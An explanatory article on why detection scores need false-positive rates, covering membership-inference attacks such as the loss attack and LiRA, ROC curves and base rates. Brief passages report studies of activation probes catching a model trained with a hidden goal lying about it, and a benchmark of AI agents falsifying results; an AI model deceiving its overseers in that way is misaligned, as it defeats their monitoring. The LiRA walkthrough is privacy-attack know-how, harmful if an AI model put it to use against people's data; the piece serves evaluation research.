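# Reporting False-Positive Rates with Detection Scores in Interpretability and Membership-Inference Evaluations

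## What are a detection score and a false-positive rate?

A detector is a procedure for deciding whether a particular thing is present in a given case. Smoke alarms and medical tests are detectors, and research on machine-learning models uses two kinds. Membership inference means deciding whether a given text, image or record was in a model's training data. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has produced tools for detecting a concept, a lie or a hidden goal in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the thing sought that the detector flags by mistake. A detection score summarizes how well the detector does over a whole set of test cases.

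Privacy auditors rely on these numbers to judge how much a model leaks about the people in its training data. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the British data-protection regulator and NIST, the American standards institute, both treat membership inference as a privacy threat. Authors with a copyright claim need evidence that a company trained on their work, and benchmark maintainers need to know whether test questions leaked into the training data. Developers and outside auditors use detectors on a model's activations to watch for lies and misuse.

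### Was this example in the training data?

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, described the basic problem for machine-learning models as determining whether a given record was in a model's training set, using the ability to query the model. In their example, a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, so anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set also learns that the patient has the disease.

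Researchers usually define membership inference as a game. In the version in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), a challenger draws a training set at random from a population, trains a model on it and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger gives the adversary either an example from the training set (a member) or an example from the same population that was not in the training set (a non-member). The adversary may query the model and must guess whether the example is a member.

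The simplest membership-inference attack is the loss-threshold attack, which *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) introduced. The loss is the penalty that training reduces, and for a classifier it is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Training lowers the loss more on the examples it uses than on others, so a low loss on an example suggests that the model trained on it. The attacker queries the model once, computes the loss from the output and compares it with a threshold. Yeom and colleagues set the threshold to the average loss on the training set, which developers often publish. Suppose that average is 0.10. If the model gives the correct label of a photograph a probability of 98%, the loss is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, and the attacker guesses "member". If the probability is only 30%, the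 loss is about 1.20 and the attacker guesses "non-member". The same calculation applies to language models, with the loss averaged over the tokens (word fragments) of a text.

The loss attack takes much less computation than the method of Shokri and colleagues, who train a set of "shadow models" to imitate the target and then train a classifier on the shadow models' behaviour. The loss attack performed nearly as well as that method on two of three image collections but fell further behind on the third.

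An example can have a low loss without having been in the training data. An ordinary handwritten "1" is easy for any competent digit classifier, so its loss is low whether or not that image was used in training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack of Yeom and colleagues identified more than 99% of the members, but only 50.5% of the examples it labelled as members actually were. Half of all the examples tested were members, so labelling every example a member would have done about as well.

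### Is it present in the activations?

The most common interpretability detector is the activation probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In the simplest design described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), the probe multiplies the activations at each token by learned weights, adds up the products and averages these sums over the text. If the average is above a threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting the model continue its answer. The paper's findings informed probes that Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch misuse.

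Such a tool is most interesting when the visible text doesn't show whether a model is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two models, only one of which had been trained to have a hidden goal. They had both models give the same denial of having such a goal, which was a lie only for the model trained to have one. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe on the activations caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials.

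A detector can be both a membership test and an activation readout. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025), for example, uses the neurons a text activates to infer whether the text was in the model's pre-training data.

### Item scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most of these detectors give each example a number, its item score, and compare it with a threshold. Papers differ on whether higher or lower scores indicate membership. *PDR* (2026), on detecting pre-training data, labels a text a member when its score is at or above the threshold, while *WildTrace* (2026), on data from the later phases of training, does so when the score is below it. From here on, a higher item score means "more likely positive", where a positive is a case in which the thing sought is present and a negative is a case in which it is absent. The item score for the loss attack is therefore the loss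 with its sign reversed. Each choice of threshold gives one operating point.

To find out how good a detector is, a tester runs it on examples whose true status is known. A positive example is a true positive (TP) if the detector flags it and a false negative (FN) if it doesn't. A negative example is a false positive (FP) if the detector flags it and a true negative (TN) if it doesn't.

Suppose a membership detector is tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. At a loose threshold, it flags 900 members and 90 non-members. At a strict threshold, it flags 300 members and one non-member.

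| Measure | Formula | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | TP / FP / FN / TN | 900 / 90 / 100 / 910 | 300 / 1 / 700 / 999 |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 90% | 30% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 9% | 0.1% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 90.9% | 99.7% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP ÷ (TP + FP) | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all examples | 90.5% | 65.0% |
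| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR) ÷ 2 | 90.5% | 65.0% |
| Base rate in the test set | (TP + FN) ÷ all examples | 50% | 50% |

The true-positive rate is also called recall or sensitivity, and statisticians call it power. Some papers, including Rezaei and Liu (2020), *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, use the term "false-alarm rate" for the false-positive rate.

The false-positive rate (FPR) and the false discovery rate (FDR) are easy to confuse because both are based on the number of false positives. The FPR divides that number by the number of negatives, and the FDR divides it by the number of flagged examples. (Strictly, the FDR is the expected value of the second ratio, and the table shows the ratio from one test.) At the loose threshold the two happen to be close, at 9% and 9.1%, but at the strict threshold the FDR is more than three times the FPR. Precision and the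 FDR also change with the base rate, the share of positives among the examples tested, whereas the TPR and FPR do not.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal in the table only because half of the test set are members. On a set of 10 members and 990 non-members, a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Membership-inference papers also use the "advantage", which Yeom and colleagues define as twice the chance of a correct guess in the coin game, minus one. The example is equally likely to be a member, in which case the guess is right with probability TPR, or a non-member, in which case it is right with probability 1 − FPR. The advantage therefore equals TPR − FPR, which is 0.81 at the loose threshold and 0.299 at the strict one.

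Readers need both columns to judge the detector. From the loose column alone, a reader would know that the detector finds most members, but not that a higher threshold would remove almost all the false accusations. From the strict column alone, a reader could think the detector is poor, since it misses 700 of the 1,000 members. Accuracy is higher at the loose threshold and precision is higher at the strict one, so the right choice depends on the use. A publisher about to accuse a company in court would want the strict threshold, while someone cleaning up a benchmark, who can easily replace a suspicious question, may well prefer the loose one.

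Readers cannot work out the error rates from a single summary number. A detector that flags 650 members and 350 non-members also has an accuracy of 65%, but its FPR is 35%, compared with 0.1% for the strict threshold in the table.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

One remedy is to plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the TPR against the FPR at every threshold, from the strictest, where the detector flags nothing, to the loosest, where it flags everything. Two points on the example detector's curve are an FPR of 0.09 with a TPR of 0.90, and an FPR of 0.001 with a TPR of 0.30. Random guessing gives the diagonal, on which the two rates are equal.

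The area under the curve, AUC or AUROC, compresses the plot into one number. It has a direct interpretation, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

AUC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the item score of a randomly chosen positive and S⁻ that of a randomly chosen negative. In words, it is the chance that the positive gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

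The formula contains no threshold, but Gao points out that anyone who uses a detector has to pick one. The two operating points in the example are consistent with AUCs from about 0.85 to 0.99, because many non-decreasing curves pass through both points. A high AUC doesn't determine the operating points either. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. The probe catches 56.8% of the agent runs that contain falsification when the threshold is set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it is set to flag 1%. The catch rates are measured over whole runs and the false-alarm rates over single turns. Since a run has many turns, the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm can be well above 2%.

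This kind of figure is called the TPR at a fixed FPR. The tester chooses a tolerable rate of false alarms, sets the threshold to match, and reports the share of positives caught. Sometimes no useful threshold gives the chosen rate. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) could not run the loss attack at an FPR of 1% on the Purchase-100X dataset, because the attack's lowest achievable FPR there was 10%. Ties can cause this. If a tenth of the non-members share the best possible item score, any threshold that flags one of them flags them all.

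### Three meanings of "detection score"

"Detection score" has a narrower technical meaning in one area of interpretability, where researchers use language models to explain a model's features, the recurring patterns they have isolated in its activations. One language model writes a short description of the text that activates a feature. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to sort a batch of passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not. The detection score measures how well the scorer sorts them, but papers use different measures. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses AUC. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses balanced accuracy on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, up to 64 of each. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for tools that extract features, computes a similar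 score as plain accuracy over fourteen passages, ten of which are drawn at random.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ widely for the same scorer. In the *SAEBench* set-up, if none of the ten random passages happens to activate the feature, a scorer that ignores the description and always answers "does not activate" gets 10 out of 14 right, or 71%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%.

From here on, "detection score" means any summary of a detector's performance over a test set, such as accuracy, AUC, precision or recall. The number a detector gives to a single example is called the item score.

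## How does leaving out the false-positive rate mislead?

Until about 2020, researchers usually described a membership-inference attack by its accuracy, precision and recall. All three can look good even when the attack wrongly flags most non-members as members. Rezaei and Liu found that every paper they examined reported only these measures. To find the false-positive rate, they re-ran a published attack against three designs of image classifier, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

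| Measure (%) | AlexNet | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.6 | 79.1 | 87.7 |
| Precision | 91.9 | 87.3 | 87.0 |
| Recall (TPR) | 86.9 | 87.9 | 98.3 |
| Balanced accuracy (not usually reported) | 74.0 | 61.7 | 66.7 |
| FPR (not usually reported) | 38.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |

The attack on DenseNet looks like the best of the three by accuracy and recall, but it flags 65% of the non-members. The attack on AlexNet is five points less accurate but flags 39%. Rezaei and Liu found the same problem when they ran two other attacks with public code on the related CIFAR-10 dataset.

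The precision is high because most of the images in the evaluation are members. CIFAR-100 has five training images for every test image, and researchers use the training images as members and the test images as non-members. Out of 5,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack on ResNet flags about 4,390 members and 645 non-members. So 87% of the flagged images are members, even though the attack wrongly flags almost two thirds of the non-members.

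Rezaei and Liu then kept the attack fixed and changed only the ratio of members to non-members in the test set. They compared the attack with a rule that labels every image a member.

| Members : non-members | Attack's TPR | Attack's FPR | Attack's precision | Precision of "always member" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 1 | 87.9% | 64.5% | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 : 1 | 87.4% | 64.8% | 57.7% | 50.0% |
| 1 : 5 | 87.8% | 64.4% | 21.4% | 16.7% |

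The TPR and FPR hardly change, because TPR is measured only on members and FPR only on non-members. Precision falls from 87% to 21%, and the accuracy implied by the two rates falls from 79% to about 44%. With five members per non-member, a rule that calls everything a member has 83% precision and 100% recall. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 91%, compared with 87% for the attack.

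A slightly less trivial rule calls an image a member if the classifier labels it correctly. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 65.7% against the ResNet, four points higher than the attack. The attack seems to have relied on much the same signal, since it flagged 84% of the non-members that the classifier labelled correctly and only 3% of those it mislabelled.

These figures describe the attack at one threshold. Rezaei and Liu could lower the FPR by moving the threshold, but this reduced accuracy. They found no attack that combined high accuracy with a low FPR, even though they told the attacker the membership status of up to 80% of the images. One variant, which measured how sharply the loss changes as the image changes, came fairly close. It reached 70% accuracy with an FPR of 6% on the images that DenseNet labelled correctly. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and Rezaei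 and Liu did not extend their conclusion to generative models, which can memorize training examples.

### Precision depends on the base rate

Suppose that a share p of N examples are positive. The detector flags TPR × pN of the positives and FPR × (1 − p)N of the negatives. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags, N cancels and leaves

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

For the attack on ResNet at a ratio of 5:1, p is 5/6, so the formula gives a precision of 0.732 / (0.732 + 0.107), or 87.2%. At 1:1 and 1:5, it gives 57.4% and 21.4%. All three values are within 0.3 percentage points of those Rezaei and Liu measured.

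The odds that a flagged example is positive equal the odds before the test multiplied by TPR/FPR. For the attack on ResNet, TPR/FPR is only 1.36. An image drawn from the 5:1 test set has 5 to 1 odds of being a member before the attack, and a flag raises those odds to 6.8 to 1.

Even a much better detector, with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1%, produces more false positives than true positives when positives are rare enough. The table shows its expected results on 100,000 examples.

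| Base rate | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Precision | FPR needed for 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25,000 | 500 | 98.0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 900 | 84.7% | 0.29% |
| 1% | 500 | 990 | 33.6% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% | 0.0026% |

A paper that tested this detector on equal numbers of members and non-members could truthfully report 98% precision. If someone then used it to search a collection in which one document in a thousand was training data, 95% of the flagged documents would not be training data. The last column assumes that the TPR stays at 50%. Each tenfold drop in the base rate requires roughly a tenfold drop in the FPR to keep the same precision.

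The formula also applies to interpretability tools. If one statement in a thousand were a lie, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe still had a TPR of 94% and an FPR of 3%, then 97% of its alarms would be false.

Evaluators often don't know what the base rate will be when a detector is used in practice. Rezaei and Liu note that a random natural image is far more likely to be a non-member than a member, but they see no practical way to estimate the true ratio of members to non-members. They therefore recommend reporting the FPR and balanced accuracy, which depend much less on that ratio. A reader who has the TPR and the FPR can calculate precision for whatever base rate fits the case.

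A reader who has only precision and recall must also know the ratio in the test set. Solving the formula for the missing rate then gives

FPR = TPR × p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision.

The loss attack on MNIST has 99% recall and 50.5% precision on a balanced test set, which implies a false-positive rate of about 97%.

### How common is the gap?

Francis and Wagner (2024), in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, found that papers on membership inference almost always test on equal numbers of members and non-members. They accept this for comparing attacks, but object that the same papers go on to claim serious privacy risks, which depend on the base rate.

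Francis and Wagner's worked example uses Texas hospital records, on which Shokri and colleagues had tested their attack. The model's training set held 10,000 of about 67,000 records. Francis and Wagner assume that the attacker knows which hospitals took part, that one person in five visited a hospital in the period, and that about a sixth of those records went into training. A target then has about a 1 in 30 chance of being a member of the training set.

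Francis and Wagner read points off published ROC curves for two attacks and convert them to precision. At an FPR of 0.01%, Shokri and colleagues' attack has a TPR of 0.2% and a precision of 40%. At the same FPR, Carlini and colleagues' attack has a TPR of 20% and a precision of 98.5%. Francis and Wagner report a far lower yield for the newer attack, one target in 8,000 at 95% precision, but the points they list do not support that figure. Their method is sound, and their own numbers show that low precision is a serious problem for the older attack but largely not for the newer one.

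They could make the conversion because Carlini and colleagues had drawn their ROC curves on logarithmic axes. On ordinary axes, FPRs below 1% take up only the leftmost 1% of the plot. Francis and Wagner cite a plot by Ye and colleagues as an example where readers cannot tell whether the attack identifies a few members with high precision.

A more recent review, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026), has a blank for the same paper by Ye and colleagues. The review covers 13 influential attacks on classifiers, each paired with the datasets its inventors had tested it on, for a total of 61 pairs. Jebreel and colleagues filled in missing rates where they could, using formulas like the one above, and recalculated precision at a base rate of 10%. They called an attack reliable on a dataset if the recalculated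 precision was at least 95%.

Only 16 of the 61 pairs passed. For several others, including all four datasets that Ye and colleagues used, the papers lacked the figures needed to tell whether they passed. The review also had too little information to check 24 pairs for overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples much better than new ones. Overfitting makes membership easier to detect.

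A figure from a balanced test is a poor guide, as the rates for some of the pairs show. The formula gives the precision at a 10% base rate.

| Attack | Dataset | TPR | FPR | Precision at 50% | Precision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 99% | 14.3% | 87.4% | 43.5% |
| Shokri and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 99% | 3.1% | 97.0% | 78.2% |
| Carlini and colleagues | Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 4.1% | 0.1% | 97.6% | 82.0% |
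| Carlini and colleagues | Texas-100 (hospital records) | 33.2% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 11.2% | 0.001% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Many recent papers report the TPR at a fixed low FPR such as 0.1%. This is a large improvement, but readers need both rates to work out how often a flag is wrong. One attack has the same FPR on Purchase-100 (shopping records) and Texas-100 (hospital records), but at a 10% base rate, 18% of its flags are wrong on Purchase-100 and under 3% are wrong on Texas-100.

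### Is membership inference a weak threat?

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference poses only a weak threat to the privacy of people whose data was used to train a classifier. They worry that developers who use membership inference to measure risk will adopt defences that reduce accuracy too much, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record.

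Besides limiting false alarms, they require that the model under attack is not heavily overfitted, that it is accurate enough for someone to deploy, and that the attacker has the computing resources to run the attack. No attack met all of these conditions while also reaching 95% precision. Only 7 of the 37 pairs with enough information involved a model that was both accurate and not heavily overfitted. The attack of Carlini and colleagues requires the attacker to train between 32 and 256 extra models. Some of the attacks that passed the precision test identified very few members, and one identified only a single member of the MNIST training set.

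Another part of the argument is that an attacker may learn little from a match. If the training data cover only some of a population, the match might belong to somebody else with the same known characteristics, so the person can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data cover everyone, as a census does, membership is already known.

Exaggerating a risk can lead to unnecessary restrictions. In 2008, researchers showed that they could tell from a genetic study's published summary statistics whether a particular person had taken part. The US National Human Genome Research Institute responded by restricting access to such statistics. Francis and Wagner recount that a 2016 workshop judged the risk to be small and the restrictions unjustified, and the restrictions are no longer in force.

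A membership-inference attack that identifies only a few members, but with near certainty, still exposes those people. Carlini and colleagues therefore object to accuracy as a measure, because it is an average and does not show whether an attack can confidently identify any members.

The review's figures partly support this reply. On CIFAR-10, the attack of Carlini and colleagues flagged 2.2% of the members at an FPR of 0.001%. Suppose a classifier trained on data from 10,000 patients were equally vulnerable, and an attacker tested 100,000 people, including all the patients. The attacker would correctly identify about 220 patients and wrongly flag about one other person. The higher TPR on CIFAR-100, 11.2%, is weaker evidence because few developers would deploy the model attacked there, which labelled 100% of its training images correctly but only 60% of new ones.

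*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) adds two reasons to take the attacks seriously. Learning that someone belongs to a sensitive group is itself a clear violation. Membership inference is also the simplest privacy attack, so it gives an easy first warning of worse leaks, such as training data extraction.

The argument about plausible deniability does not really answer the first of these points, because it concerns deducing an unknown attribute from a match. When every record in the training set comes from an addiction clinic, for example, membership is itself the sensitive fact. Jebreel and colleagues list this case among the possible harms. The resources the attack requires are a good reason to doubt that strangers will use it, but a developer auditing its own model usually has them. The review also leaves generative models, including large language models,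 for future work.

An average FPR can also hide where an attack is unreliable. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine an auditor who uses an attack in court to show that a company trained on sensitive data. The company could discredit the auditor by measuring the attack's FPR on just those similar examples.

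### Reporting rules in older fields

Researchers who build intrusion detectors, programs that watch computers for break-ins, faced the same problem two decades earlier. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small site that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If the detector classifies the records in groups of ten, two of the 100,000 groups it classifies each day contain intrusions, a base rate of 0.002%.

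Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same FPR, a more realistic TPR of 70% would lower that share to 58%. A seemingly low FPR of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of all alarms would be real.

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

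Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits intrusion-detection systems more than the ability to recognize intrusions does. Several of the detectors he reviewed had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high for his scenario. Studies of power station and factory operators suggested to him that most people would lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. He advised judging the FPR against the number of intrusions a site expects. When Rezaei and Liu called for membership-inference papers to report FPRs, they cited intrusion detection as a field where this was already good practice.

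Medicine has gone further and written its expectations into a checklist. STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, first appeared in 2003. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, updated it to 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should include. Several of them bear directly on false positives:

- a table of test results against true diagnoses, which for a yes-or-no test contains the four counts TP, FP, FN and TN;
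- estimates of accuracy with their uncertainty, such as 95% confidence intervals;
- the threshold for a positive result, and whether the researchers chose it in advance;
- the other illnesses found among people who do not have the disease in question.

The table of counts makes a separate rule about the FPR unnecessary. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* explains, for dental research, that readers can use such a table to recalculate the base rate and the reported measures, and to calculate others that a study left out.

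Bossuyt and colleagues also warn that sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity (one minus the FPR) vary with the patients and with the tests those patients have already had. A rate measured on one set of negatives may therefore not hold for another, which limits the advice to publish the two rates and let readers supply the base rate. The item on other illnesses lets readers see which negatives the study used.

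According to the EQUATOR Network's record, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published a version of STARD for tests that use AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, in September 2025. It has 40 items, 14 of them new. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing detectors of AI-written research papers, works through the list item by item, so the checklist can evidently be used for detectors outside medicine. In its paraphrase, STARD-AI keeps the table of counts and the confidence intervals. Under a new item, studies report whether the test data reflect how the condition is distributed among the people doctors will test, so a study with an artificial 50% base rate would have to disclose it.

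Checklists have improved reporting only modestly so far. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies reported an average of 1.4 more items after the 2003 version of the STARD checklist appeared. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of bedside ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Studies are especially likely to omit the table of counts. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* covers 114 studies from the journal *European Radiology*. Fewer than 20% of them included the table, although 99% named at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract.

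## Why report detection at a low false-positive rate, not accuracy or AUC?

True- and false-positive counts describe a detector at one threshold, so researchers comparing detectors must agree on where to set it. In membership inference, they usually follow Carlini and colleagues, who argued for thresholds strict enough to flag almost no non-members.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks on a group of users. Attack A gives the right answer for everyone in a known 0.1% of the users and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Out of 100,000 users, attack A is right about its 100 targets and, on average, 49,950 of the others. That makes 50,050, the same average as attack B. The two attacks have the same accuracy, but attack A exposes 100 people, while attack B's guesses are too unreliable to act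 on.

Accuracy also counts a missed member and a false accusation as equally bad, but attackers rarely care about both equally. For example, an attacker extracting training data has a model generate many texts, then uses membership inference to pick out the memorized ones. Missing a few matters little to this attacker, but every false positive makes the collection less useful.

### The loss attack's surest guesses

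The loss-threshold attack shows the same problem in practice. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and held out another 25,000 as non-members. They used standard techniques to limit overfitting, and the classifier labelled 92% of new images correctly. The attack reached a balanced accuracy of 60% against this classifier, which looks like a moderate privacy leak.

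They then examined the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates most likely to be members. Only 48% were members, slightly below chance. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member. The attack is therefore good at ruling out membership but useless for establishing it. An attack with these strengths reversed would have the same balanced accuracy but be a much greater threat to privacy.

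A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it selects the images that are easiest for any classifier, whether or not they were in the training data. The attack had a TPR of 0% at an FPR of 0.1%, and did no better than random guessing at any FPR below 20%.

### What AUC leaves out

AUC averages the TPR over all false-positive rates, including those no attacker would tolerate. Carlini and colleagues point out that FPRs above 50% account for more than half of the score, because the ROC curve is highest there. They put Attack A's AUC at about 51%, and a direct calculation gives 50.1%, barely above the 50% of random guessing. The loss attack has a higher AUC, although it cannot confidently identify anyone.

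Real attacks with the same AUC can also differ greatly at a low FPR. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares a new attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with an older attack, GradNorm. Both have an AUC of about 0.81, but at an FPR of 0.01% the new attack identifies 2.76% of the members and GradNorm identifies 0.11%.

Drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes makes such differences visible. Each tenfold drop in the FPR then takes up the same width, so 0.001% to 0.01% gets as much room as 10% to 100%. Attack A's curve is almost indistinguishable from the random-guessing diagonal on ordinary axes, but the two separate clearly at the left of a logarithmic plot. At an FPR of 0.001%, attack A catches 0.1% of members, 100 times the 0.001% that random guessing catches.

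Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to always publish the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. They treat the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.001% or 0.1%, as an optional summary for quick comparisons. Many later papers report only the summary.

They prefer TPR and FPR to precision and recall because precision depends on the base rate, which is often unknown. They also found that the precision and recall in several earlier papers corresponded to FPRs between 3% and 40%, which they consider too high to be useful. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) adds the practical problem that, in most cases, evaluators cannot find an attack's precision at a chosen recall.

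### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

Carlini and colleagues designed the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) for the low-FPR end of the ROC curve. It compares the hypothesis that a particular example was in the model's training data with the hypothesis that it was not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of what the attacker observes under the first hypothesis, divided by its probability under the second.

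The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies this ratio. It states that among all tests with a given FPR, the one that flags cases with a sufficiently high likelihood ratio has the highest TPR. Flagging a possible observation adds its probability for non-members to the FPR and its probability for members to the TPR. The likelihood ratio is therefore the TPR gained per unit of FPR, so the best test flags the observations with the highest ratios until it reaches the given FPR.

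Nobody can calculate the probability of an entire neural network under either hypothesis. LiRA therefore uses a single number, the model's confidence in the correct label, and estimates its distribution under each hypothesis.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which later papers also call reference models, on random halves of a pool of data. Each example in the pool is in the training data of half the models, so one set of models serves for every example. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models for most datasets and 64 for the larger ImageNet collection.
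2. For a given example, the attacker asks each shadow model for the probability p that it assigns to the correct label, and converts it to s = ln(p / (1 − p)). The raw probabilities crowd together near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from the models that trained on the example and another to the values from the models that did not.
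4. The attacker queries the target model, calculates s for it, and divides the height of the "trained on it" curve at that point by the height of the "not trained on it" curve. This ratio is the item score.
5. The attacker flags the example if the ratio is above a threshold, which sets the FPR.

Two invented photos show how LiRA and the loss attack can disagree. For both photos, the fitted distributions have a standard deviation of 1 on the converted scale.

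| | Easy photo | Hard photo |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the distribution without training on it | s = 4 (98.2% confidence) | s = −1 (26.9%) |
| Centre of the distribution with training on it | s = 5 (99.3%) | s = 3 (95.3%) |
| Target model's confidence | 98% (s = 3.9) | 90% (s = 2.2) |
| Loss | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.54 | 120 |

The easy photo has the lower loss, so the loss attack ranks it as the more likely member. LiRA ranks the hard photo far higher because a model that never trained on it would very rarely give it 90% confidence, while any classifier would give the easy photo about 98%.

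Fitting normal distributions matters most at very low FPRs. With 128 shadow models of each kind, an attacker is unlikely to observe a one-in-100,000 event, so must estimate its probability from the fitted curve. Carlini and colleagues report that fitting normal distributions let them match the attack of Ye and colleagues, which assumes no particular distribution shape, with 400 times fewer models.

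The lemma guarantees the best possible test only if both distributions are exactly right. LiRA approximates them, and it discards everything about the target model except its confidence on the example. The lemma therefore explains the attack's design but doesn't prove that the attack is the strongest possible.

The FPR in a LiRA evaluation is also usually an average over examples. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan et al., 2026) shows that a single threshold gives different examples different false-positive rates. With a threshold of 100, LiRA would wrongly flag the hard photo for about one in 1,200 models that had not trained on it, and the easy photo for about one in 6 million. An average FPR is enough for counting how many members an attack can find, but not for estimating how likely the attack is to wrongly flag a particular person as a member.

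The offline version of LiRA avoids this problem. The attacker trains only models without the example and estimates the probability that such a model would be at least as confident as the target. This probability is 54% for the easy photo and 0.07% for the hard one. Flagging an example whenever its probability is below 0.1% gives every example an FPR of about 0.1%, provided the normal distributions fit. The offline version also takes less compute, because the attacker doesn't have to train new models for each new example. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was at most 20% lower than the full version's.

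### How the ranking of attacks changes

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks under the same conditions. The earlier attacks included those by Yeom and colleagues and by Shokri and colleagues, one by Sablayrolles and colleagues that adjusts the loss threshold for each example, and one by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about unusual examples. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

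| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

LiRA ranks first on every measure, including accuracy. But accuracy ranks the other attacks in nearly the reverse of their order by TPR at a low FPR. The attack of Long et al. has the lowest accuracy but the second-highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, because it does not label any of the least unusual 90% of images as members.

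The choice of metric can also change which models look safer. The CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled 90% of new images correctly and the ImageNet classifiers only 65%. The attack's AUC was higher for models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Judged by AUC alone, the CIFAR-10 models looked safer, but LiRA was more successful against them at low FPRs.

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the main benchmark for new attacks.

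### The case for AUC

AUC needs no threshold, so researchers can compare results without first agreeing on a tolerable FPR. It is also less noisy than the TPR at a very low FPR because it uses all the test examples, while that TPR depends heavily on the few non-members with the highest item scores.

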